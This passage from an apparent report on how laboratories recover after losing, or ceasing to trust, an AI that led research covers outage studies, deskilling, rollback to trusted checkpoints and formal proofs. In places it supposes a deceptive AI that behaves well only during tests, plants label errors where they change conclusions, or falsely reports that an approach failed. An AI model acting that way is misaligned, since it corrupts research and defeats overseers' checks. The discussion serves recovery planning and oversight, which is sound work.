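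The dates support much of that reading. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning. The plant opened about a year late, in roughly spring 2006, and the Center reports that NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning therefore took about as long as NNSA had expected, and GAO noted that the plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Mismanagement explains why recovery finished a year late, but NNSA had allowed two years for relearning partly because the knowledge had been lost.

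Fogbank also shows that recovery time depends on when counting starts. The achieved recovery time was about eight years from the decision to resume production in 2000, but only two from the opening of the new plant. A laboratory that timed only the last stage of its recovery could similarly leave out most of the delay.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a Los Alamos journal article that provides the best evidence that the records were incomplete. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant produced a purer material than the old one had. The purer material did not work because the warhead design turned out to depend on an impurity in the original, so NNSA had to change the process to keep the impurity in.

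### Understanding that no person ever had

The original makers of Fogbank apparently relied on the impurity without documenting it or testing for it. If they never knew that it mattered, bringing them out of retirement might not have solved the problem.

That situation could be common in research that an AI leads. Naur assumed that a program's theory had once been in people's heads, and that some of it would usually survive there. The supervisors of an AI-led research line may have set its goals and approved its results without ever learning why the work took the form it did. Once the AI is gone, the laboratory has no former colleague to ask. People would have to study the line by changing things and seeing what happened, and their explanation might differ from the AI's. The AI may return after an outage and answer their questions, but after a loss of trust they could not rely on its answers.

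One reply is that an AI can keep far better records than people do. It can easily log every setting, failed attempt and rejected option, while human researchers tend to write down what seems important at the time. If Fogbank's makers had recorded the full composition of every batch, the new team could have compared its own material with theirs and found the difference sooner, even though nobody in the 1980s had understood it. AI agents also often begin a session with no record of the last one except their files. Anything they need to continue must be in those files or in their general training, so if an AI has carried a research line through many sessions, the line's files are at least good enough for that AI.

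A note that is complete for an AI may leave out steps that a person needs. Written instructions always leave gaps, and MacKenzie argues that readers can fill those gaps only if they share enough of the writer's technical background.

Fuller records also take longer to read. Suppose an AI leaves 3,000 pages on a research line and a researcher can absorb 50 pages a day. One person would need 60 working days, four times the reading-in period in the worked example. Ten people could divide the pages and finish in six days, but each would have read only a tenth of them. An index or summary would help if its writer knew what the readers would need.

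If an AI is no longer trusted, any records it wrote after the trusted point are also affected work. An AI's stated reason for a choice may also not be what led to it, even when nobody suspects deception. Automatic logs from ordinary software are safer, but they record what happened and seldom the reasons for it.

A laboratory could test its records by giving them to researchers who have never worked on the line and timing how long they take, without AI, to make a change that the notes do not describe. If they needed 40 days instead of 15, the recovery time in the worked example would rise from 50 working days to 75.

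Naur recommended that newcomers work closely with the people who already had the theory. Researchers can do something similar while they still have an AI they trust, by doing part of the research themselves and questioning the AI about the rest. This would slow the work a little every week, and the laboratory would have to judge how much speed to give up for a shorter recovery.

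## How quickly people have recovered, and how lost practice slows them

Laboratories don't report recovery times, so the closest evidence comes from programmers and office workers who lost access to AI for hours, days or weeks, and from university departments that permanently lost scientists. Studies of doctors and students also give some idea of how well people work without AI after relying on it.

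### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. The ban ended four weeks later, on April 28. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare the two groups on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the time of every change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. It covered about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then returned to normal. The 50% figure counts only releases (finished versions of a program that other people can download) by users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. About 2.4%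 of those users made a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no clear fall in the same users' total activity or in their changes to code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no systematic effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, with one exception. The share of users who closed an issue (a reported bug or requested change) on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base of 1.4%.

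Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became slightly more active during the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving these users code with errors they could not recognize, or it may have distracted them. The data do not show which explanation is correct.

Four days is a short time in software development, where a piece of work can take weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) counted the new projects, code changes and proposed changes of 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian output was 6.4% lower than the other two countries' output would predict. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it was 15.2% lower and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT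 came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

The two later studies disagree about beginners, but they define beginners differently and measure different things. The 2024 paper counts about half of all users as less experienced and measures whether they did anything on a given day. The 2025 paper measures how much the newest quarter of users did in a week. So beginners could have been active on slightly more days and still produced less.

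If Italian programmers had been learning to manage without ChatGPT, their losses should have shrunk from week to week. The loss was about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of six to nine percentage points, so the data are consistent with either a quick recovery or none.

Many of the programmers still had AI help during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban and then faded over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. The authors concluded that the brief fall in releases probably reflected the time people spent getting around the ban. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, also stayed available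 throughout. The sources disagree about whether Claude and Bard were available. The 2024 paper treats both as accessible during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe after it.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that these other routes made little difference. They get similar results from the first week alone, when they expect few people to have found a way around the ban. But the surge in searches came on the first working day, so the first week is a poor test. They also compare programming languages. Output fell by 5.2% in those that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in those it did not. One would expect a smaller fall in the supported languages if some people had switched to Copilot, but the gap is too small to be sure.

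The rebound therefore can't be used to estimate unaided recovery time. The loss was also small compared with what a laboratory where AI leads much of the work would lose. A fall of 6.4% corresponds to a speed-up factor of about 1.07, averaged over everyone, including programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If one in five had used it and the ban didn't affect the rest, the users would have lost 32%, still far less than the 75% that a team with a speed-up factor of 4 would lose.

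### Waiting for the AI to come back

Most interruptions last hours, not weeks. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related computing services between January 2025 and October 2026. He then compared the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where many people run automatic trading programs. Ethereum records when someone publishes a new program and when that program trades.

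When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts publishing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level on the same day. It was 82% one day later, 66% after two days and 123% after three. Wu's explanation is that people write, test and prepare a program before releasing it, so an outage delays both the programs that were almost ready and those that people were still writing and would have released two days later. Programs that were already running kept trading at their normal rate.

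The rebound recovered only part of what the traders had lost. The shortfalls over the first three days add up to 0.85 of a normal day's count, and the next day, the third after the outage, made up 0.23 of a normal day. That left a net loss of roughly six-tenths of a normal day, or about 15% of the usual count over the four days. Some of the missing work may have appeared later. The rise on the third day after the outage could also be chance, since the plausible range is 90% to 169% of the usual level.

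The fall on the day of the outage is better established. It holds under several ways of identifying traders, and the same traders kept publishing other kinds of program at close to the normal rate. On Base, a second blockchain, releases of new trading programs did not fall overall during outages, although some narrower measures did. Wu also can't observe which traders used AI, or whether they switched to another provider.

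These traders had their AI back within hours, so the three days measure how long a short interruption takes to pass through a development process, not how quickly anyone learned to write trading programs without AI. Many of the traders may not have tried to.

Interviews and diaries suggest why people might wait. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked heavy users of AI in South Korea to give it up for four consecutive working days. Ten people, four of them graduate students, completed the study. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterward.

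The participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take without AI. Some put tasks off until the study ended, while others accepted lower quality, such as unpolished English in an email to a professor. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Participants were also reluctant to burden other people by asking for help, though two who did ask found it more useful than asking an AI.

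Both habits would distort a laboratory's attempt to measure its own recovery time. Researchers who estimate it from memory will probably guess too low. A timed exercise should be more accurate, but if it lasts only a few days, people can put off the hardest tasks until it ends. Suppose a team normally completes 20 tasks a week, and completes eight in a week without AI. If those eight were the easiest, the team would fall below 40% of its normal speed once only the hard ones remained. The laboratory could reduce this problem by including difficult work that is due before the AI returns.

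Participants said they understood their work better when they had to construct the reasoning themselves, without the AI. A team that takes over a research line needs that kind of understanding. However, the participants were ten volunteers who knew the AI would be back in four days, which is a small and unusual sample, and the study did not measure their output.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

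The best evidence on lasting losses of research capacity comes from Germany and Austria. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Losses of scientists and buildings both varied widely across science departments, so *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) could estimate the effect of each separately.

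He found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies) in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not persist. Dismissing leading scientists did the most damage because they had helped attract other good scientists.

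Losing an AI that has been leading a research line is like losing the scientists, because the reasons behind the work may disappear with it. But a laboratory can often buy a replacement, as it could for the buildings. A developer can also restore exactly the same model after an outage, as if every dismissed scientist had returned with their abilities intact.

The loss of leading scientists mattered for so long because their departments struggled to attract others, but this applies less clearly to AI. A laboratory without AI might also struggle to recruit researchers if its rivals still had it. If every laboratory lost AI at once, none would have that disadvantage, but none could hire people from a place where the work had continued normally.

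The two cases also differ in how much recent practice the remaining people have. A German chemist who lost a colleague still did chemistry every day. A laboratory that loses its AI keeps all its staff, but they may not have done the work themselves for months or years.

Waldinger's results therefore don't give a recovery time that a laboratory could adopt, but they show that research output can settle at a lower level after a permanent loss instead of recovering.

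### Skill after a period of AI use

Medicine is an easier field in which to study whether people can still do work they have shared with an AI, because hospitals already count how often doctors find what they are looking for. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

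The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a relative fall of about 21%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. It notes that the study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the difference.

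*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that came closer to a withdrawal of AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, so each doctor served as their own comparison. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

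| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI.

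The trial does not settle the matter. The AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with the detection rate falling to as low as about 23% after AI, almost as large a fall as in Poland.

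Recovery time depends more on whether a loss of skill lasts than on how large it is at first. In the worked example of a research line's recovery, if lost practice lowered the team's output at restart by 21%, recovery would take about 53 working days instead of 50. If the same loss also permanently lowered the ceiling on unaided output, the ceiling would be just under 0.20 units a day, and the team would never reach its minimum acceptable level.

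AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had not had it. A version that gave hints without direct answers eliminated the gap. In a laboratory, senior researchers might need to revive old skills, while junior ones who have only ever worked with AI might need to learn them for the first time.

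Some people become better at unaided work after using AI. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept their faster pace, apparently because they had absorbed its methods. Support agents see the assistant's suggestions and reuse them in the next similar call. The supervisor of an AI-led research line may see little more than its results, and so probably learns less this way.

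### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI and regain them. Its equation for skill is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and D is the share of tasks they give to the AI. The left side is the rate at which skill changes, α is the learning rate, and β is the forgetting rate. Residual capacity, ε, lets people relearn a skill they have almost completely lost. For an institution, it might include training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

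The first half of the right side describes learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill to build on or little left to learn. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

For example, with the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and ε = 0.01), a person with half of full skill who gives 80% of tasks to an AI loses about 0.009 of skill per unit of time. Learning adds about 0.003, and forgetting removes 0.012. To stay at half of full skill, the person would have to keep doing about 54% of the tasks.

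When the AI disappears, D becomes zero and forgetting stops. The time needed to climb from skill H₀ to skill H₁ is then:

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / ((H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁))] / (α(1 + ε))

Park and colleagues report that recovery time rises from 28.0 units when residual capacity is 0.25 to 77.8 when it is 0.01. The formula gives almost exactly these figures for a climb from 1% to 50% of full skill. It also shows what happens from other starting points:

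| Skill left when the AI goes | Units of time to reach 50%, with ε = 0.25 | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 42 |
| 1% | 28 | 78 |
| None | 29 | 92 |

Residual capacity makes a modest difference to people who have kept 30% of their skill and a large difference to people who have kept almost none. When residual capacity is low, progress is also slowest at the start. Going from 1% to 10% takes 36 of the 78 units, but in the worked example's recovery curve, people improve fastest at the start. If the model is right, a laboratory whose researchers had nearly lost a skill might see little progress for weeks and wrongly conclude that they could not relearn it.

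The paper overstates how permanent a complete loss of skill would be. The main text calls such a loss practically irreversible, and the supplement says that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 units to reach 50%, but the paper's own equation gives 92 units. The larger figure seems to be based on the very slow initial rate of learning and to ignore that learning speeds up as skill returns.

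The model also includes an equation for delegation, in which people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate more. Park and colleagues used both equations to simulate 100 people working with an AI rated at 0.9 on the same scale as human skill. With no required practice, average human skill settled at 0.159. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, it settled at 0.305.

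The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, which is easy to misread as preserving 92% of it. People who practised one day in five still ended up with less than a third of full skill. With a residual capacity of 0.01, that practice would still halve the time needed to get back to 50% skill, from about 32 units (starting at 0.159) to about 16 (starting at 0.305). At 40% practice, skill settled at 0.528, so people would already be above 50% when the AI disappeared. A laboratory would have to weigh these gains against the time it reserved for practice.

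### How well the evidence supports the model

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to evidence from four fields, using a single figure from each for how much skill people had lost after a given time. For colonoscopy, that figure was the 21% fall in Poland, which they treated as the result of 12 weeks of AI use. One adjustable number can always match one measurement exactly, so the match does not test the model, as they acknowledge.

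A second measurement would help test whether the decline continues. At the rate fitted to the Polish data, doctors would lose 64% of their skill in a year, and their detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10%. The three-month figure would fit equally well if the detection rate dropped to 22.4% and stayed there. No study in the paper distinguishes between these possibilities, and the Norwegian trial shows no sign of such a steep decline.

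Some of the four figures do not measure a loss of skill over time. The students' 17% is a gap between two groups that were learning something new. For pilots, the authors treat a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years of flying with automation. For navigation, they convert a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a loss of about 30%.

The recovery times are less certain still, because these fits don't measure how fast people relearn. The paper sets the learning rate at 1.0 for the four fields, uses 0.05 as the baseline for its simulations and estimates 0.013 from school tests. With a residual capacity of 0.01, climbing from 1% to 50% would take about 4 units at a rate of 1.0, 78 at 0.05 and 299 at 0.013. A laboratory can't turn 78 units into a recovery time objective, because a unit has no fixed length. The forgetting rates are per session in one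 field, per week in another and per month in the other two.

The school tests provide more data but are less like research. The data are 102 mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Internet use serves as the measure of delegation to technology. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Two simpler statistical models fit the scores slightly better but needed 16 and 30 parameters.

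Such a close fit does not show that delegation caused the decline, because many other things in children's lives changed as internet use rose. The average score across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018, and then to 472 in 2022, so 17 of the 28 points were lost in a period that included the pandemic. The pupils also sat these tests before ChatGPT was in general use. Their results might show how technology affects how children learn school mathematics, but they don't show how fast an experienced researcher relearns to design an experiment.

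Outages can preserve skill only if people use them to practise. In the model's simulations, average skill settled at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time, but the model assumes that everyone does the work by hand whenever the AI fails. The people in the diary study put off some of their work when they lost AI, and the drop in new trading programs suggests that many traders did the same.

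To make its own estimate, a laboratory would have to take the AI away and then test the same researchers repeatedly on work they could not postpone. Two or three tests over several weeks would begin to show how fast the researchers were improving and whether they were leveling off below the standard the laboratory needs.

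## Recovery point for AI-produced work

In December 2021 a faulty program deleted about 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups from a supercomputer at Kyoto University. The files took up about 77 terabytes, according to the university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). Backups could restore the files of ten groups but not those of the other four. The permanent loss was therefore smaller than 77 terabytes, but the university's figures do not include its size.

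The Stack reported the cause, citing a letter from the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Part of the backup script deleted log files more than ten days old. The supplier released a new version of the script, with a renamed variable, while the old version was still running. The computer switched to the new script partway through, had no value for the renamed variable, and deleted researchers' files instead of logs. The Stack describes the deleted files as backups, but the university's notices show that they were originals.

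People who set a recovery point objective assume that a disruption will destroy the newest work. The Kyoto deletion instead removed files that nobody had changed since December 3 and left newer ones intact, so a group could have kept its recent results and lost the measurements behind them.

Kyoto University made its backups by synchronizing one storage area with another, so a file deleted from the original was also deleted from the copy at the next synchronization. Files could not be recovered if the backup had run after they disappeared, according to the announcement translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021). The deletion went on for about 43 hours, and more frequent synchronization would probably have deleted more of the backup copies. The university's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the system was then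 changed to keep deleted files for about a week, so they can be recovered if someone notices the loss within that time.

### Why more frequent backups do not help

Faulty results from an AI are harder to notice than missing files, and the backup system copies them along with everything else.

Engineers who run supercomputers have a theory for a similar problem. A stray particle can change a number in a computer's memory without stopping the calculation, which is called a silent error. Long calculations save their state at intervals so that they can restart after a crash, but any state saved after a silent error may contain the error too. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, estimated the average time lost to each error, when errors are rare:

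time lost = T/2 + μ + D + R

Here T is the interval between saved states, μ is the average delay before anyone discovers the error, and D and R are the times to restart the machine and reload the saved state. Suppose discovery takes 30 days on average and restarting takes almost no time. Each error then loses 30.5 days with daily saves and 30.02 days with hourly saves. Aupy and colleagues also showed that the best saving interval does not depend on the discovery delay, correcting an earlier paper's claim that it does.

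Saving more often can do harm when storage holds only a fixed number of copies, because the copies then cover a shorter period. If k copies are saved at intervals of T, and discovery delays follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance that an error is older than every copy is at most e^(−(k−1)T/μ). For ten copies and an average delay of 30 days, that limit is 74% with daily saving and 12% with weekly saving.

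A laboratory can often afford to keep every version of its files, which removes this risk but doesn't show which version to trust. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make an AI agent corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings. Protected backups restored the files in every case they tested, but which saved version to trust remained an open question.

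### How far back the trusted point lies

A laboratory can trust a state of its research, even one that an AI produced, if people have since checked it by means that do not rely on that AI. Let N be the moment someone learns of a fault, F the moment the fault began, and C the last such independent check before F. The distance back to the trusted point is:

N − C = (N − F) + (F − C)

The first bracket is the delay in discovering the fault. The second is at most the interval between checks. So in the worst case, the trusted point is the discovery delay plus one full interval in the past.

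In the worked example of a research line's recovery, the fault began 30 working days before the report. If the team checked all its work independently every 20 working days, its last check before the fault could have been almost 20 days earlier, putting the trusted point almost 50 working days before the report. With a speed-up factor of 4, that is equivalent to nearly 200 days of unaided work.

A team that is sure when the fault began might keep the work done between the last check and that date. It would then be relying on the AI having worked correctly during that period, and on its own date for the fault, which could be too late.

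At least one of the 20-day checks must have missed the fault after it began. A perfect check would have exposed the fault within 20 days, and the team would never have to go back more than one interval. Real checks are worse at finding faults whose effects are still small. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that become detectable only as they grow. If every error becomes detectable within 21 days, counting the day it occurs, the paper's simplest scheme would check every 20 days and keep two saved states. Passing a check today certifies the state saved at the previous check, because any error in that state would be detectable by now. Today's state stays provisional until the next check. If a check fails, the calculation returns to the older saved state, at most 40 days back.

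The scheme needs a known limit on how long an error can stay hidden, which research doesn't have. Researchers might find a wrong assumption in an analysis after a week or after ten years.

If the laboratory can't tell when the fault began, it has to return to the last independent check that would have caught this kind of fault. There may be no such check. Suppose a team has used an AI for 18 months, about 375 working days, and only the same AI has checked its work. The team would have to return to the point before it began using the AI. At a speed-up factor of 4, redoing the work since then without the AI would take the same people 1,500 working days, or about six years.

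Supercomputers can search for an error-free saved state by trial and error. The method in *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) restarts from the latest saved state and, if the same error appears again, goes back to an older one. This works because the machine detects the error each time by running two copies of the program and comparing them. A research team using the same approach would need weeks for each attempt and might not recognize the fault when it came back.

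If the laboratory suspects deception, an independent check still counts as long as people directly examined the results. Tests of the AI's general behaviour do not count, because the AI may have behaved well only during the tests.

Different parts of a research line can also have different trusted points. A laboratory may have to roll its analysis back a year but still be able to use this morning's instrument readings, provided the AI did not control the instrument.

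### Work built on doubted results

The affected work includes everything that people or other systems later built on the doubted AI's output. A diagram of boxes and arrows can show how far it extends. Suppose one arrow runs from a set of raw measurements to a data set that the AI cleaned with its own script, a second from the cleaned data to an experiment, and a third from the experiment to an estimate of some quantity. Two arrows leave the estimate, one to a draft paper and the other to a simulation that a second team wrote without AI. A researcher has also done another experiment by hand on the raw measurements, and its results go into the same draft paper.

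If the script is in doubt, the laboratory can follow the arrows forward to find the affected items, which are the cleaned data, the experiment, the estimate, the simulation and the draft paper. The simulation is affected because one of its inputs came from the estimate, even though its code may be perfect and no AI worked on it. The raw measurements and the experiment done by hand are not affected. It makes sense to check the script first, since five other items depend on it.

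To draw the diagram, a laboratory needs a record of what depends on what. Computer-checked mathematics has unusually good records. Prove2Me, the platform behind the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, tracks which theorems depend on which, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform. If someone found a fault in one theorem, software could list everything that relied on it. The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so replacing a bad proof of a true statement need not affect the results that rely on that statement.

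Research on AI agents has made less progress. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, drew on 683 papers and found little evidence about how to repair what an agent has built on bad stored information. They point out that an attacker needs only one successful path, while a recovery must address every place where the bad information could become active again. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have studied how an agent revises a stored item, but not how the revision reaches other items derived from it.

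Some dependencies are not recorded in any file. A researcher may have chosen an experiment because of something the AI found months earlier. A team may also have dropped an approach because an AI wrongly reported that it failed. The damage in that case is work that nobody did, so it does not appear in a dependency graph.

### Checking the work or redoing it

Once a laboratory knows which work is affected, it can either check that work or discard it and start again from the trusted point. The worked example assumes that the last sound check fell on the day the fault began, so the trusted point is 30 working days back. It also assumes that computer-checked proofs make up 40% of the work since then, that re-verifying work takes a quarter of the effort of redoing it, and that two-thirds of what the team checks will pass. All these figures are invented.

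| Step | Days of work for the unaided team |
|---|---|
| Work since the trusted point (30 × 4) | 120 |
| Computer-checked work, which stands (40%) | 48 |
| Work in doubt | 72 |
| Cost of re-verifying it (a quarter of 72) | 18 |
| Cost of redoing the third that fails | 24 |
| Total cost of checking first (18 + 24) | 42 |

Redoing everything in doubt would take 72 days, so checking first saves 30.

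To find the general rule, let W be the work in doubt, v the cost of checking as a share of the cost of redoing, and p the share that will pass. Checking first costs W × (v + 1 − p), and redoing everything costs W. Checking first is cheaper when:

v < p

In the example, v is 0.25 and p is about 0.67. Checking would still pay if just over a quarter of the work passed.

The team can save time by applying the rule to each kind of work separately. Suppose the 72 days consist of 48 days of code and 24 days of data labels. Checking the code takes an eighth as long as redoing it, and five-sixths of it passes. Checking the labels takes half as long as redoing them, and only a third pass. Checking everything would still take 18 days, and redoing what fails would take 24. But for the labels, v is larger than p, so the team should redo them without checking. It then spends 6 days checking code, 8 redoing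 the code that fails and 24 redoing labels, for a total of 38 days instead of 42.

Checks also miss faults. Let m be the share of the doubted work that is faulty but passes, and c the eventual cost of each missed fault, as a multiple of what it would have cost to redo that work now. The rule becomes:

v + m × c < p

If m is 5%, then 3.6 of the 72 days' work is faulty and slips through. If each fault later costs five times as much to put right, because people have built on it, the missed faults add 18 days. The total rises from 42 to 60, still less than 72. Checking first stops paying when a missed fault costs more than about eight times as much as redoing the work. (The rule assumes that redone work is sound, which flatters redoing, since unaided people make mistakes too.)

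A laboratory could have a different AI model do the checking. That would probably make v much smaller, but it could make m larger, because models often make the same mistakes.

The 42 days are for a team working at full unaided speed, but the team is slower at first. In the worked example, it restarts at 40% of that speed, 28 working days after the report. If it checks and redoes work at the same gradually improving pace, the 42 days of work take about 53 working days. The team reaches its minimum acceptable level on day 50, but it doesn't get back to where it believed it was when the report arrived until around day 81.

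### Which kinds of output survive distrust

The cost of checking and the share that passes depend heavily on what the AI produced. A plausible ranking, from the easiest output to rescue to the hardest, is:

| Output | How people can check it without the doubted AI | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Run a proof checker and read the statement | The proof may be of the wrong statement |
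| Experiments that people can rerun | Run them again and compare the results | A rerun repeats any mistake in the design or the code |
| Code | Read it, test it, or compare it with a separately written version | Tests may not reach a rare or deliberate flaw |
| Data labels | Relabel a random sample by hand | A few wrong labels in critical places can change a result |
| Judgements about what to study | Ask other experts, and wait | Nobody sees the results of research that the team did not do |

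Individual cases can break this order. People can check a short program with thorough tests more easily than an experiment that takes a month to run.

Experiments rank above code because a rerun tests the specific result the laboratory wants to use, while a program has to work on inputs nobody has tried yet. Supercomputer engineers also rely on repetition. Benoit and colleagues describe a machine repeating part of a calculation until two results match, on the assumption that two errors will never produce the same wrong answer. That assumption is reasonable for errors caused by stray particles, but it fails when both runs of an experiment use the same faulty script.

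Labels are harder because each one is a small judgement. Suppose an AI labelled 10,000 images, and people relabel a random 300 and find no errors. They can then be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the labels are wrong, which still allows up to 100 errors. Scattered errors might do little harm, but a deceptive AI could have placed its errors where they would change the conclusion.

Judgements about what to study come last because a laboratory has nothing to compare them with. If an AI steered a team away from a good question, the team could be working in the wrong direction even if all its completed work were correct.

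### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Formal proofs survive best because a simple program can check them, no matter who wrote them. Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, are detailed enough for a small program called the kernel to check every step.

Anthropic published its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, but about 7% of the substantive lines in the finished proof come from those attempts. Lean had checked these lines as strictly as the others, so later work could build on them despite the agents' confusion.

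Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that one problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team proved by another route.

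Those errors were in work that mathematicians had published and relied on for decades. A trusted point is independent of the doubted AI but not necessarily correct, so a laboratory that returns to its older human work may also bring back mistakes that people made in it.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. If a definition accidentally described something that does not exist, Lean would still accept a proof about it. This kind of error was easy to rule out for Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem takes one line to state, and a comparison program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

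On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first part of a famous open problem. Five outside physicists then checked that the proof's Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the proof's 1,147-page version written in ordinary mathematical language.

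The written version of a proof may also differ from the version that Lean checked. On September 8, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two do not match. At one step, for example, the code splits an expression differently from the paper, and it does not use an outside result that the paper cites. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

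If a laboratory lost trust in the AI behind such a result, the theorem in the code would still hold, but the paper would be affected work. A researcher who had taken an intermediate step from the paper would have to check that step separately.

The checker could have a fault, as Lean has in the past. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Having several versions matters most for proofs that nobody could read through, such as the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

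Few laboratories could expect 40% of their work to stand on this basis. For example, Lean can't check a claim that a new training method makes a model more reliable, because the claim has no formal statement.

### How much people can review

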